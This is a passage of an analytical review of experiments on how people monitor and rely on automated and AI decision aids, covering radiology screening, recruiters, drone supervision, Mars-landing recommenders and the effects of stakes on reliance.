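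The volunteers noticed the difference in reliability, rating their trust at 3.82 out of 5 in the Safe session and 2.93 in the Risky one. But their minds wandered about equally often in both, with no significant effect of reliability. Thoughts unrelated to the task rose from 30% of answers in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten. When their minds had wandered, volunteers rated the task as less demanding and their pupils were smaller, which the researchers interpret as a sign of disengagement.

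Volunteers appear to have caught a larger share of the autopilot's errors when it was rarely wrong (92%) than when it was often wrong (87%). These percentages correct an apparent label swap in the paper, which lists an average of 23.41 detected errors for the Safe session, when the autopilot was rarely wrong, even though that session contained only five errors. Three of the five fell in the last 12 encounters, when volunteers' minds were wandering most.

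This experiment is a weak basis for generalising. The errors were easy to see, because an orange circle appeared around an obstacle when the drone came too close, and the volunteers had almost nothing else to do. Gouraud and colleagues did not design the experiment to measure performance, and they note that complacency may take longer to develop in novices. Still, the high catch rates agree with the 1993 finding that people monitor well when it is their only task. They also suggest that mind-wandering may do little harm if the error is conspicuous enough to regain a person's attention.

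### Rarity and the criterion

The best evidence on rarity among professionals comes from cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, varied how common cancer was, not how common AI errors were. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital, raising the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. No radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases, half of them with cancer, in a single laboratory session.

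The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers that their practice had missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

Radiologists also raised false alarms on fewer healthy cases in the clinic (20%) than in the laboratory (27%), although this difference was not statistically significant. Fewer detections and fewer false alarms are what we would expect if people demanded more evidence. If we treat the readers as a single reader, d', which measures how well they told cancers from healthy scans, fell from about 1.8 in the laboratory to 1.4 in the clinic, and the criterion c rose from −0.3 to 0.2. The change in d' may be chance, since the clinic figures come from one reading of each case. But it would also fit earlier findings, cited by Evans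 and colleagues, that people end a visual search sooner when targets are rare.

The comparison is weakened by the radiologists' knowledge that the laboratory session was a study and that no patient's treatment depended on it. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, so it cannot easily explain why the radiologists missed more cancers there. They also explain that a cleaner experiment is impossible, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their ordinary patients had cancer, and a laboratory session with 1% prevalence would require them to read thousands of healthy scans.

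Missing more cancers when they are rare can be the right choice. If one case in a hundred had cancer, an ideal reader with a d' of 1.5 who thought a false alarm as bad as a missed cancer would catch only about 1% of cancers. The radiologists caught 70%. By the formula for the best threshold, their clinic results would suit a reader who considers a missed cancer about 80 times as bad as a false alarm, which is a reasonable view for a screening doctor. The same calculation for the laboratory gives a ratio of only 1.7, so the radiologists may have cared much less about misses there and still found more cancers because they expected more of them.

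Applying this to AI errors requires an inference, because the researchers did not vary how often the software's marks on the mammograms were wrong. Cancers missed by good software would be rarer than cancers overall. If 0.3% of women screened have cancer and the software misses one cancer in ten, a radiologist will see a cancer the software missed on about one scan in 3,300. If the effect of rarity extends to these cases, it could be even stronger. False marks on healthy scans may be far more common, so the same radiologist might remain quite alert to them.

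### Effort and the recruiter experiment

People may check less when they expect to find fewer errors, because checking takes effort. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* starts with a mathematical model of this choice. A correct decision is worth 1 to the worker, and the effort of checking subtracts C, which is between 0 and 0.5. Checking always leads to the right answer, so the worker checks only when the chance that the machine is wrong is greater than C.

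A simplified example shows how a better machine can lead to worse decisions. Suppose that a correct decision is worth 1, checking takes effort equivalent to 0.2, and every recommendation is equally likely to be wrong. If the machine is wrong 25% of the time, the worker checks every case and is always right, for a net gain of 0.8 per case. If it is wrong 15% of the time, the worker never checks and is right 85% of the time, for a net gain of 0.85. Accuracy is 15 points lower with the better machine, but the worker is better off and has reasoned correctly. An employer who is harmed by the errors but doesn't do the checking would prefer the worse machine.

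Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 applications for a software job. They had to decide whom to interview based on mathematical ability alone. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so the right answers were known. Recruiters had either no AI or one that was about 75% accurate, about 85% accurate or perfect. The instructions stated the AI's accuracy, giving it as "more than 99%" for the perfect one. Recruiters learned the right answers for the first 12 applications, including eight with AI advice. The main analysis covers the other 32 and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

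| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct interview decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |

These figures add the estimated effect of each AI to the average for recruiters without one. Dell’Acqua concludes that recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one. The accuracy of their interview decisions differed by one percentage point, which is far from significant (p = 0.52). The conclusion is based on a second measure, which combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. Recruiters with the worse AI scored about 7.4 on this measure and those with the better AI about 7.2 (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls). A recruiter can score higher on this measure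 by being more confident in the same correct decisions.

The difference in time is much clearer, but it does not quite show that the better AI made recruiters less attentive. Recruiters with the better AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, while those with the worse AI spent about 50% longer. Recruiters with the worse AI did not open significantly more sections of the applications, so it is unclear what they did with the extra ten seconds.

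Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, objects to how people have described the result. He quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which states that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". The comparison with no AI contradicts the paper, in which recruiters with the better AI scored slightly higher than those with none on both measures. Collins also points out that the better AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own. The recruiters' interventions lowered this to about 74%, so they would have done better by deferring to it more.

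Most of this criticism agrees with the figures in the paper, but Collins makes two slips. Collins writes that recruiters with the "bad AI" would have reached 85% by doing nothing, when the correct figure is 75%. Collins also suggests that the pre-registration emphasized the confidence measure over the interview decision, but Dell'Acqua states that both were pre-registered as main measures.

Collins raises a separate doubt about the cause. The instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the worse one as performing "well" with "some mistakes". Recruiters may have reacted to these words rather than to the percentages. They could hardly have learned from practice which AI they had, since over eight applications the better one would make 1.2 errors on average and the worse one 2. Collins expects the difference in accuracy not to replicate, but is more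 optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

The paper gives no catch rate, but we can estimate one. When there are only two answers, the share of all cases in which people follow wrong advice is

(1 + F − A − r) / 2

where F is the share of recommendations they follow, A is their accuracy and r is the AI's reliability. For the better AI this gives about 7% of cases, out of the 15% in which it was wrong, so recruiters caught roughly half of its errors. For the worse AI, the formula gives a catch rate of about 95%. That is hard to believe of people who were right only 72% of the time unaided. The AI's accuracy on these 32 applications may have differed from the stated figure. The direction fits the effort explanation, but it also fits an ideal operator, who would follow an 85% accurate AI more readily than a 75% accurate one.

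The same estimates suggest that recruiters rejected about 22% of the better AI's correct recommendations. They rejected about 15% of the perfect AI's recommendations, despite the instructions. Experienced recruiters followed their own judgement more, which made them less accurate when the AI was perfect. In the model, a worker who makes an effort always finds the right answer, but the recruiters without AI got more than a quarter of their decisions wrong. An experiment with a task that people can do well when they try would be a much better test of whether a good AI makes them stop trying.

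### Noticing that reliability has fallen

An operator who has come to trust a system also has to notice if it gets worse. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how far reliability has to fall before people report a drop. They reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid.

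Each participant completed 12 scenarios. Each scenario began with at least 60 training trials with an aid that was 75% or 90% reliable, followed by 100 trials in which its reliability stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower. Participants checked the aid's individual outputs, which were their only sign of a change, and pressed a "Failure" button when they thought its overall reliability had fallen.

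The researchers estimated how far an aid's reliability had to drop for a participant to have a 50% chance of reporting a failure. After 100 trials, the required drop was 2.5 percentage points for the aid that started at 75% reliability and 4.6 points for the one that started at 90%. The better aid's errors therefore had to rise by almost half, from 10% to 14.6% of trials. In the first 60 trials, participants needed larger drops with both aids, and the required drop did not differ reliably between them.

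A higher threshold could mean that people were less able to notice the change or more reluctant to report it. The fitted model can separate these two explanations. It gives the following chances that a typical participant would have reported a failure by the end of the 100 trials.

| Actual drop in reliability | Aid started at 75% | Aid started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
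| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

The threshold for the 75% aid is low partly because, when nothing had changed, people still reported a failure nearly a third of the time. For a 5-point drop, these figures correspond to a d' of about 1.0 for the 75% aid and 1.5 for the 90% aid, so people were better at telling a real drop from no drop when the aid had been more reliable. They were also more reluctant to report a drop in that case, with a criterion c of about 0.6, compared with 0 for the 75% aid.

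The better sensitivity is statistically expected, because a 5-point drop is easier to distinguish from chance when errors are rarer. The drop raises the expected number of errors in 100 trials from 10 to 15 for the better aid, and from 25 to 30 for the worse one. If errors fall at random, someone who counted them perfectly and knew the original rate would have a d' of about 1.5 for the better aid and 1.1 for the worse. The participants came close to both values, although the comparison is rough because they could press the button at any time.

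Their reluctance is harder to justify. Reliability had fallen in two-thirds of the scenarios for each aid, so participants had no reason to require more evidence of failure for the better one. Tan and colleagues suggest that people who expect a system to be reliable attribute its early errors to chance. That would be sensible in a workplace where systems seldom deteriorate, and participants may have brought the habit to the study.

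People sometimes keep relying on automation even after a much more obvious failure. In experiments by Riley that Gawron describes, students could choose whether to let an automated system sort characters into letters and numbers. The share who used it did not fall after it failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using it the whole time it was failing.

### What goes beyond an ideal operator

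An ideal operator raises the criterion when errors are rare, and the radiologists in the clinic may have raised theirs by less than rarity alone would justify. Their results would indicate poor judgement only if they caught fewer cancers than the harm of missing one warrants, and Evans and colleagues did not measure that harm.

Reduced effort can also be rational. The worker in Dell'Acqua's model correctly weighs the effort of checking against the chance of an error, but considers only the consequences for themselves. A radiologist who skips a careful look saves a minute, but the patient bears most of the harm if the software was wrong. An operator who properly weighed the time saved against the harm to the patient would check more, so operators check too little when they have too little at stake or underestimate the risk.

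Shifting attention away from a reliable system makes sense if it improves performance elsewhere. In the complacency experiment, people missed many failures without doing measurably better at the tracking task. Those whose automation consistently missed 7 of 16 malfunctions had at least as much reason to watch it as people whose automation varied in reliability. Their misses are the clearest sign in this research that people monitor less well than they ideally should. The automation's constant reliability, rather than the rarity of its failures, seems to have caused these misses.

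Lapses of vigilance also fall short of the ideal, because a person whose mind has wandered has not weighed whether to keep looking. But in the drone experiment, minds wandered just as often with the unreliable autopilot as with the reliable one. Lapses can make people miss errors whether they are rare or common, and they matter more with a reliable system mainly because the operator has to wait so long for the next error.

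## A direct test: Mars landing decisions with a perfect and a flawed recommender

In most of the experiments on rare errors, people could not predict which cases the automation would get wrong. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, three engineers at the Georgia Institute of Technology, built a task in which some people could. Their recommender failed only in certain weather, which only some participants saw. Their 2022 paper, *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, reported the results with a perfect version of the recommender. Their 2023 paper, *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, added the flawed version.

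### Showing people what the AI knew

The researchers start from the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a standard model of decision making. A recommender usually observes (gathers the information) and orients (works out what it implies), then suggests a decision. The person has to approve or veto the suggestion without having done either of the first two steps. But research on how people make difficult decisions in real settings suggests that the choice is often easy for someone who has spent enough time judging the situation.

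Srivastava and colleagues therefore proposed showing people the information the AI had used before showing them its advice. They call this information context. It is meant to create shared situation awareness, in which the person and the AI have the same understanding of the facts they need for the task. Developers need to know only what goes into the AI to use this approach, so it works even when nobody can explain how the AI reaches its answers.

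### The task

Each experiment had 90 participants from Prolific, an online recruitment platform, and none of them needed to know anything about spaceflight. They played the commander of a craft in orbit around Mars who had to land a probe. After some training videos and six practice rounds, which they had to pass, they made decisions about ten landings with no time limit. Each landing had up to four steps:

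1. Some participants saw three screens of context, showing the positions of navigation satellites, the dust storms and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. They judged whether conditions were safe or risky, and then saw the AI's judgement on the same question.
2. Everyone saw six charts of the trajectory the AI had proposed, covering matters such as heating and acceleration, with shading for safe, risky and dangerous values. They made a first decision to execute the landing or abort it.
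3. The AI, called the Mission Computer, gave its own verdict on whether to execute or abort.
4. The participant made the final decision.

One group of participants skipped the first step, a second looked at the context screens, and a third also answered a question about each screen, such as which satellite was closest to Mars. Within each of the three groups, some people had to mark every chart as "Good", "Bad" or "Maybe".

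The Mission Computer's answers were scripted. The perfect version was right about all ten landings. The flawed version was right about six and failed under a specific weather condition that the researchers did not disclose. They chose 60% reliability because it was below the 70% threshold under which imperfect automation supposedly stops being useful. If the AI failed every time the condition occurred, as the description suggests, its error boundary was about as simple as possible.

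### Results with the perfect AI

The perfect AI was always right, so participants whose first decision matched its verdict were also right. The accuracy of these first decisions was mostly between 60% and 85% for people without context, and between 80% and 95% for people with it. Context therefore improved people's judgement before they had any advice on whether to land.

Once people saw the AI's verdict, the gap closed, and final agreement with the AI averaged about 90% whatever context they had been given. Those without context changed their minds more often. Because this AI was always right, everyone who changed their mind to match it corrected a mistake, and those without context had more mistakes to correct. Srivastava and colleagues describe this as a tendency to over-rely on the AI, but overreliance means accepting wrong advice. In the 2023 paper, they accept that agreeing with a perfect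 AI "may be seen as positive behavior". The same habit could still be harmful with a worse AI, which is a good reason to test one.

Participants also rejected about one correct recommendation in ten. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment did much the same with a perfect AI, although they had been told how accurate it was.

### Results with the flawed AI

When the AI was wrong, people with more context were less likely to agree with it in their final decision. Average agreement with its wrong advice fell towards 40%, so the catch rate rose towards 60%. When the AI was right, agreement rose towards 100%.

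The table gives the statistical tests for the effect of context. F compares the differences between groups with the variation among people within each group, so a larger F is stronger evidence of an effect.

| Measure | Perfect AI | Flawed AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement before the AI's verdict | F = 10.425, p = 0.0001 | F = 1.577, p = 0.2127 |
| Final agreement on all landings | F = 0.076, p = 0.9265 | F = 2.597, p = 0.0806 |
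| Final agreement when the AI was wrong | No such landings | F = 8.115, p = 0.0006 |

With the flawed AI, context had a clear effect only on landings where the advice was wrong. The researchers ran this test after finding no significant effect on agreement overall, so it may not have been part of their original plan. Even so, its p-value of 0.0006 would be significant after a correction for ten such tests.

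Overall agreement was a poor measure of the effect of context, because it rises when people accept more right advice and falls when they reject more wrong advice, though both are improvements. For example, context might make people 10 percentage points more likely to accept right advice and 20 points less likely to accept wrong advice. With six right recommendations and four wrong ones, overall agreement would fall by only 2 points (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20), while the share of correct decisions would rise by 14 points (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20).

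Srivastava and colleagues treat 60% as the ideal level of agreement with an AI that is right 60% of the time. A perfect operator would agree that often, but so would someone who accepted six of the ten recommendations at random and made the right decision only 52% of the time on average. Someone who accepted all four wrong recommendations and two of the right ones would also agree 60% of the time, but would be right about only two of the ten landings. Raees and Papangelis favour a definition of appropriate reliance that avoids this problem because it requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

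The same difficulty affects shared situation awareness, which the researchers measured by how often a person's judgement matched the AI's, a method they call a "crude measure". Two teammates can agree for different reasons, and a person who agrees with an AI's mistake may understand the situation very badly. The researchers also could not measure the situation awareness of people who saw no context, so they inferred from better decisions that it had improved.

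Giving people context did not significantly change their trust in the AI's capabilities (p = 0.4764). According to the abstract of the 2023 paper, context calibrated trust accurately, but according to the discussion, trust depended on the AI's reliability and not on context. People given context reported more effort and mental demand.

### Context compared with explanations

A common alternative is to have the AI explain its recommendation. Srivastava and Feigh (2024), in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, compared the two approaches using the flawed AI and data from 180 people, who were given context, an explanation, both or neither.

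The AI's verdict came with a one-sentence explanation that cited two or three of the charts. One example was that the heating looked risky and the acceleration and landing figures looked particularly bad. The cited charts supported the verdict when it was right, but were ambiguous or contradicted it when it was wrong.

People with no help made the correct final decision on about 70% of landings. Those with context, an explanation or both were right on about 80%. Each kind of help was significantly better than none, but the differences between them were not significant.

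People could not have raised their accuracy just by rejecting more advice. If they had overridden an extra 10% of all recommendations at random, they would have caught more errors, but their accuracy would have fallen by 2 points because most of the advice was right. They must have become better at choosing which advice to reject.

People with context seem to have caught more than half of the recommender's errors while rejecting little of its good advice. They were right on about 80% of landings and accepted about 40% of the wrong recommendations, which implies that they rejected only about 7% of the right ones. This is an estimate from rounded averages. People without help were right on about 70% of landings, so they must have caught at least a quarter of the errors, even if they accepted all the good advice.

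Srivastava and Feigh conclude that context reduces overreliance more than explanations do. They base this on sway, their measure of how often people changed their first decision to match the AI's. People with only an explanation did this somewhat more often than people with context. The paper gives F = 3.469 and p < 0.0001 for the effect of the type of help on sway, but with the reported 3 and 172 degrees of freedom, that F corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02. The effect is still significant at the usual 0.05 level, but the evidence is much weaker than the paper reports.

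Sway also combines switches to the AI's answer that improved the decision with switches that made it worse, and the published comparison does not separate them. Separate rates for right and wrong advice would show whether explanations had misled people. *Beyond AI advice* calculates these rates for cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. The similar final accuracy suggests that any extra harm was small, or that extra good changes offset it.

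The comparison is even less certain because only the explanation groups were new. The data for people with context and people with no help came from the earlier experiments. People were not randomly assigned between the earlier and new groups, so those groups may have differed to begin with. The follow-up also does not independently confirm the benefit of context, since it counts some of the same people again.

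The explanations also made the AI's errors unusually easy to catch. A participant who read that a chart supported landing could look at the chart and see that it did not. Errors would be harder to catch if the AI gave plausible but false reasons.

Srivastava and Feigh report that participants with no help took about 3 seconds per landing. That is hardly enough time to read six charts and make two decisions, so either the unit is wrong or these participants barely looked at the charts. Landings took longer with either kind of help, but most of the extra time came from having to mark each chart. Marking the charts also had a significant effect on accuracy in the published table (p = 0.0137), although in the text Srivastava and Feigh report a significant effect only for the type of help.

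### Whether people found the error boundary

The researchers report that people caught more errors. In the follow-up, Srivastava and Feigh also write that people with context could better "pinpoint" the conditions in which the AI erred. The abstract of *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, the journal version of the two-phase study, uses the same word.

Neither the 2023 paper nor the 2024 one reports asking participants when the AI failed. The researchers measured participants' decisions and completion times, and used questionnaires to assess trust and workload. Because participants agreed less often with wrong advice, the researchers inferred that they had found the boundary.

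But participants could catch these errors without knowing anything about the boundary. The weather was relevant both to whether the probe could land safely and to whether the AI would fail. Someone who saw a dangerous storm could abort for that reason alone, and would have done the same with a different AI or no AI. This explanation is plausible because context improved people's first decisions with the perfect AI, which had no errors to predict.

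People with context had another clue in the AI's judgement of the conditions, which was always right, even in the experiment where its final advice was often wrong. Srivastava and colleagues note that the AI's errors "were all risky", which probably means that it recommended landing when it should have recommended aborting. If so, a participant could have seen the AI rate the conditions as risky and then recommend landing anyway. Noticing that contradiction is a way to check the case without remembering earlier failures.

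If all four errors were recommendations to land, greater caution would also have caught some of them, and a participant who aborted every mission would have caught them all. Agreement with correct advice also rose, which counts against caution as the explanation. How strongly it does so depends on how many of the six correct recommendations were to land, since a cautious person would readily accept advice to abort.

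Participants also had little opportunity to learn the boundary from experience. They received feedback in the practice rounds but none during the ten scored landings, according to Srivastava and Feigh. Jones and colleagues found that students adjusted to an assistant's record only when they had feedback. They conclude that people may misplace their trust in an AI when they lack both feedback and a confident understanding of the subject. The Mars participants' understanding came from a short training session.

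Participants could have learned the boundary of the AI's errors without feedback. A participant who was confident that a storm made landing unsafe could treat the AI's advice to land as a mistake, and might notice that such mistakes always happened in the same weather. But this participant would have to catch the errors first, so knowledge of the boundary would result from successful checking rather than cause it.

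The existing data could help separate these explanations. The researchers balanced the order of the landings, so they could compare how often people caught the first error they met with how often they caught the fourth. The catch rate should rise if people were learning the boundary, but it could be just as high on the first error if they were only reading the weather and the charts. The papers combine all ten landings and do not report this comparison.

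### How far the results reach

The study cannot show how the catch rate changes with reliability, because the perfect AI makes no errors to catch and the catch rate is therefore measured only at 60% reliability. At that level, the AI is wrong in four of every ten cases, which gives operators much more reason to stay alert than if it were wrong in four of every thousand.

The measurement is also rough because each person saw only four errors, so an individual's catch rate can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. If the 90 participants were divided evenly, each of the three context groups had 30 people and 120 wrong recommendations in total. A group's catch rate of 60% would then have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points if every decision were independent, and up to 18 points if each person caught either all of the errors or none.

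Another source of uncertainty is that everyone saw the same scenarios, so all these decisions concern the same four mistakes. The statistical analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between landings. If one of those mistakes was especially easy to catch for people who had seen the weather, it could account for much of the result.

Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the errors so that novices could detect them. This was sensible, because if nobody could catch the errors, the experiment would show nothing about context. But it means the 60% figure doesn't estimate how many errors a flight controller would catch. A professional would understand the charts better and might know from experience which conditions cause the software to make mistakes, but the errors left in a well-tested system would be harder to see.

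The stakes were fictional. In a talk also titled *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, Srivastava and Feigh (2022) described a crew that must land a probe or see its mission fail. No one lost anything if the probe crashed, and the papers mention no payment that depended on the decisions. The papers also do not specify how much worse a crash was than an unnecessary abort. Without that ratio, we cannot work out how much evidence of error an ideal operator would have required, or whether accepting 40% of the wrong advice was too much.

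Finally, the study did not test the order in which people saw the information, although the 2023 paper presents order as the essence of the technique. People saw the context before the AI's advice or not at all, and everyone made a first decision before seeing the advice. Context might help just as much if it came after the advice, or it might help less.

At most, the results show that participants caught more of the AI's errors when they could see the condition on which it failed. This is useful for designers because many recommenders rely on data that their operators never see. The results don't show whether participants learned anything about the recommender, or what would happen if it failed less often.

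### An experiment that could settle the rest

A better test could keep the Mars task and use an AI that is always wrong in one kind of dust storm and always right otherwise. The researchers would vary its reliability only by changing how often these storms occurred. With storms in 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% of landings, the AI would be 60%, 80%, 90% and 95% reliable, but its error boundary would stay the same.

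Each participant would make 200 decisions, over several sessions if necessary. Ten stormy landings would be identical for everyone and come at the same points in the sequence. At 95% reliability, these would be the AI's only errors, and at 60% they would be ten of its 80 errors. The main result would be how often each group caught these ten errors, so neither the difficulty of the errors nor the time spent on the task could explain a difference between groups.

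Storms should be unrelated to whether landing is safe. In half the stormy landings, the right choice would be to execute the landing, and the AI would wrongly recommend aborting. People who just became more cautious in storms would then catch only half the errors. The charts would normally be enough to identify the right choice, but on some landings they would be ambiguous, and only someone who knew that the AI failed in storms could reliably catch its mistake.

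At each level of reliability, half of the participants would see the weather and half would not. Half of each group would learn the outcome after every landing. The AI would give no separate judgement of the conditions, so it could not contradict itself. At the end, participants would say when they thought the AI failed and predict from the weather alone whether it would be right about some new landings. Asking only at the end would avoid prompting them to look for a pattern.

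This design has 16 groups. If people's true catch rates vary with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, about 45 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference between two groups. That comes to 720 participants, four times as many as in the follow-up study. Some extra participants should do the task without an AI, to show whether its advice helps. Everyone's pay should depend on their decisions, with a stated penalty for each kind of mistake, so that the researchers can compare participants with an ideal operator.

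Suppose people with the 95% reliable AI caught fewer of the ten errors than people with the 60% reliable one. If they also could not say when the AI failed, they had probably seen too few failures to learn from. If they could say that it failed in storms but still accepted its advice, they did not use what they knew, perhaps because they had stopped looking at the weather. If they also overrode correct advice less often, and their sensitivity was the same, they had become more reluctant to override but no worse at recognising errors.

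## What high stakes change

The Mars participants had nothing to lose if a probe crashed, whereas radiologists, nurses and pilots make decisions that can lead to deaths. Whether they check advice more carefully as a result depends on why the stakes are high. Stakes can be high because an error would cause a large loss, because the operator is personally accountable for the mistake, or because nobody can undo the decision. All three are often present at once, but they affect an operator differently.

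### Loss, accountability and irreversibility

Larger losses justify more effort on checking, but they do not change an ideal operator's threshold for overriding, which depends on how harmful the two mistakes are relative to each other. If both mistakes become a hundred times as harmful, a careful check is worth a hundred times as much. In the earlier example of a 90% reliable recommender, examining the evidence prevented about 12 wrong decisions per 1,000 cases. If each wrong decision costs $10, the checks are worth 12 cents a case, and most operators should skip them. If each costs $1,000, the checks are worth $12 a case.

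A surgeon for whom an unnecessary operation would do as much harm as a missed disease should therefore look harder without leaning either way.

Accountability means that the operator suffers for the mistake as well as the patient. It can bring the operator's interests closer to the patient's, but only if the blame matches the harm. Let A be the blame an operator expects for accepting wrong advice and O the blame for overriding right advice. An operator who cares only about blame will override when

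P(wrong | evidence) > O / (O + A)

If following wrong advice and overriding correct advice are equally bad for the operator, they override as soon as the advice is more likely to be wrong than right. If overriding correct advice is three times as bad, perhaps because they would have to explain why they ignored an approved system, they wait until they are 75% sure the advice is wrong. Such an operator might study every case closely and still let more errors through. Blame can also favour overriding, for instance where a hospital investigates every missed cancer but nobody counts unnecessary scans.

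Irreversibility raises the expected loss from a mistake by removing the chance to correct it. If an uncorrected error causes a loss L, and someone will fix it in time with probability u, the expected loss is (1 − u)L, ignoring the cost of the repair. A $100,000 error with a 90% chance of being fixed in time therefore has an expected loss of $10,000.

An operator facing an irreversible choice may also be able to wait for more information. Suppose that accepting wrong advice or overriding right advice causes a loss of 100, while waiting causes a loss of 5 and reveals whether the advice is right. Waiting is then the best choice whenever the chance that the advice is wrong is between 5% and 95%. A surgeon can often order another scan before operating, but a pilot in a storm may have only seconds to decide. Such time pressure removes the option to wait, which is most valuable when a choice is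 irreversible.

### What a laboratory can reproduce

Researchers can reproduce the ratio of gains to losses in a high-stakes decision by paying for right decisions and charging for wrong ones, but they cannot reproduce the size of the losses. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, promised some participants a £4.50 bonus that they could lose through poor accuracy, then paid everyone in full. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, charged 80 cents for a wrong answer but topped up the pay of anyone who earned less than $20 an hour.

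Accountability is harder to imitate in a study. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, told radiologists that a senior colleague would compare their performance with that of the other participants, although no such comparison took place. The researchers acknowledge that the radiologists' mistakes had no real legal, financial or ethical repercussions.

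None of these three studies compared reversible decisions with irreversible ones. Researchers can prevent participants from changing an answer in a laboratory, but they cannot subject them to lasting harm.

Models built on such experiments have the same gap. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* simulates nurses working with AI, drawing on three randomised experiments with 3,502 participants. It finds that reliance rises only modestly as the AI becomes more accurate. But the simulation leaves out time pressure and organisational accountability, which the researchers think substantially affect how people rely on AI at work.

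### Two experiments with money at stake

Johnson's participants diagnosed an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures called Blockies. A Blocky was ill if its "X-ray" showed at least two of a set of symptoms. Each participant judged the same 40 images twice, first alone and then with an AI. The raised-stakes group was told that the disease was life-threatening and its treatment invasive, while the low-stakes group was told that the disease was mild and its treatment carried little risk.

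Haduong and Smith asked people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people are right only about 55% of the time. Participants judged each of 24 reviews, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. They did eight reviews with an ordinary bonus, eight with an added penalty for mistakes, and eight in which they had to answer within 30 seconds to earn the bonus. About a third of the participants saw no explanation of the AI's answers, another third saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI, and the rest read a justification written by ChatGPT.

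| | Johnson | Haduong and Smith |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 52 (24 low stakes, 28 raised) | 302, each under all three conditions |
| Lower stakes | £1.50 bonus, shrinking below 75% accuracy | $0.50 for each right answer |
| Higher stakes | £4.50 bonus, shrinking below 90% accuracy | The same, minus $0.80 for each wrong answer |
| Reliability of the AI | 70% | 50% |
| Effect on time | Longer, by 0.44 standard deviations | 40% longer on the first judgement, 10% longer on the advice |
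| Right answers that people kept despite wrong advice | 42% with low stakes, 33% with raised stakes (medians) | 6% fewer with no explanation, 8% fewer with ChatGPT's, no change with highlighting |

Johnson expected raised stakes to improve accuracy and reduce overreliance, but accuracy did not differ between the groups, and the raised-stakes group accepted more wrong advice. The evidence for this increase in overreliance is weak, because the difference (r = 0.27) is only just significant and the narrower measure in the table just misses significance (p = 0.054). Johnson also reports a significant difference in time, but a gap of 0.44 standard deviations between groups of 24 and 28 would normally give a p-value of about 0.12. Both groups rated the task's importance at a median of 5 out of 5, so the raised-stakes group may not have felt that much more was at stake.

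In Johnson's fitted model, people who took longer under raised stakes caught neither more nor fewer errors. In the low-stakes group, people who took one standard deviation longer had about three times the odds of keeping a right answer (odds ratio 3.09). For the raised-stakes group, the model multiplies that ratio by 0.32, which gives 0.99. This result is weaker than the claim in Johnson's abstract that participants increasingly deferred to wrong advice as they took longer.

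Haduong and Smith also expected the penalty to improve people's use of advice, but they rejected that hypothesis. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The penalty helped in one combination, where the risk of losing money led people who saw highlighted words to accept more correct advice. But the highlighting itself had made people less likely to accept correct advice, perhaps because it picked out meaningless words such as "is". The penalty did not raise their acceptance above that of people who saw no explanation.

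The time limit did more harm. People rushed, using about 20 of the 30 seconds allowed per review, and overall accuracy fell. Those who read ChatGPT's justifications became significantly less likely both to accept right advice and to reject wrong advice. One participant said of the timed cases, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision". ChatGPT had written each justification to fit the AI's answer, so wrong answers came with arguments too.

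In both experiments, people with more money at stake took longer but used advice no better overall. They may have had little ability to tell good advice from bad. On images where the AI contradicted their earlier answer, the median participant in Johnson's low-stakes group rejected 42% of the wrong advice and 39% of the right advice. In the raised-stakes group, both figures were 33%. That puts d' close to zero in both groups, so participants had almost no skill to apply by trying harder. The main change with higher stakes was that people deferred to the AI more.

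If an AI is right more often than a person who cannot tell when its advice is wrong, it can be sensible for that person to defer to it more. But the raised-stakes group had a good financial reason not to copy this AI. Someone who accepted all of its advice would have been right 70% of the time. If the bonus shrank steadily with errors, that person would have lost a third of it in the low-stakes group and all of it in the raised-stakes group.

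Higher stakes might help more when people have a way to check than in tasks like judging hotel reviews, where they have no test to run. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and others, programmers could run tests to find a hidden defect, and they spent longer on the tasks where they fixed one.

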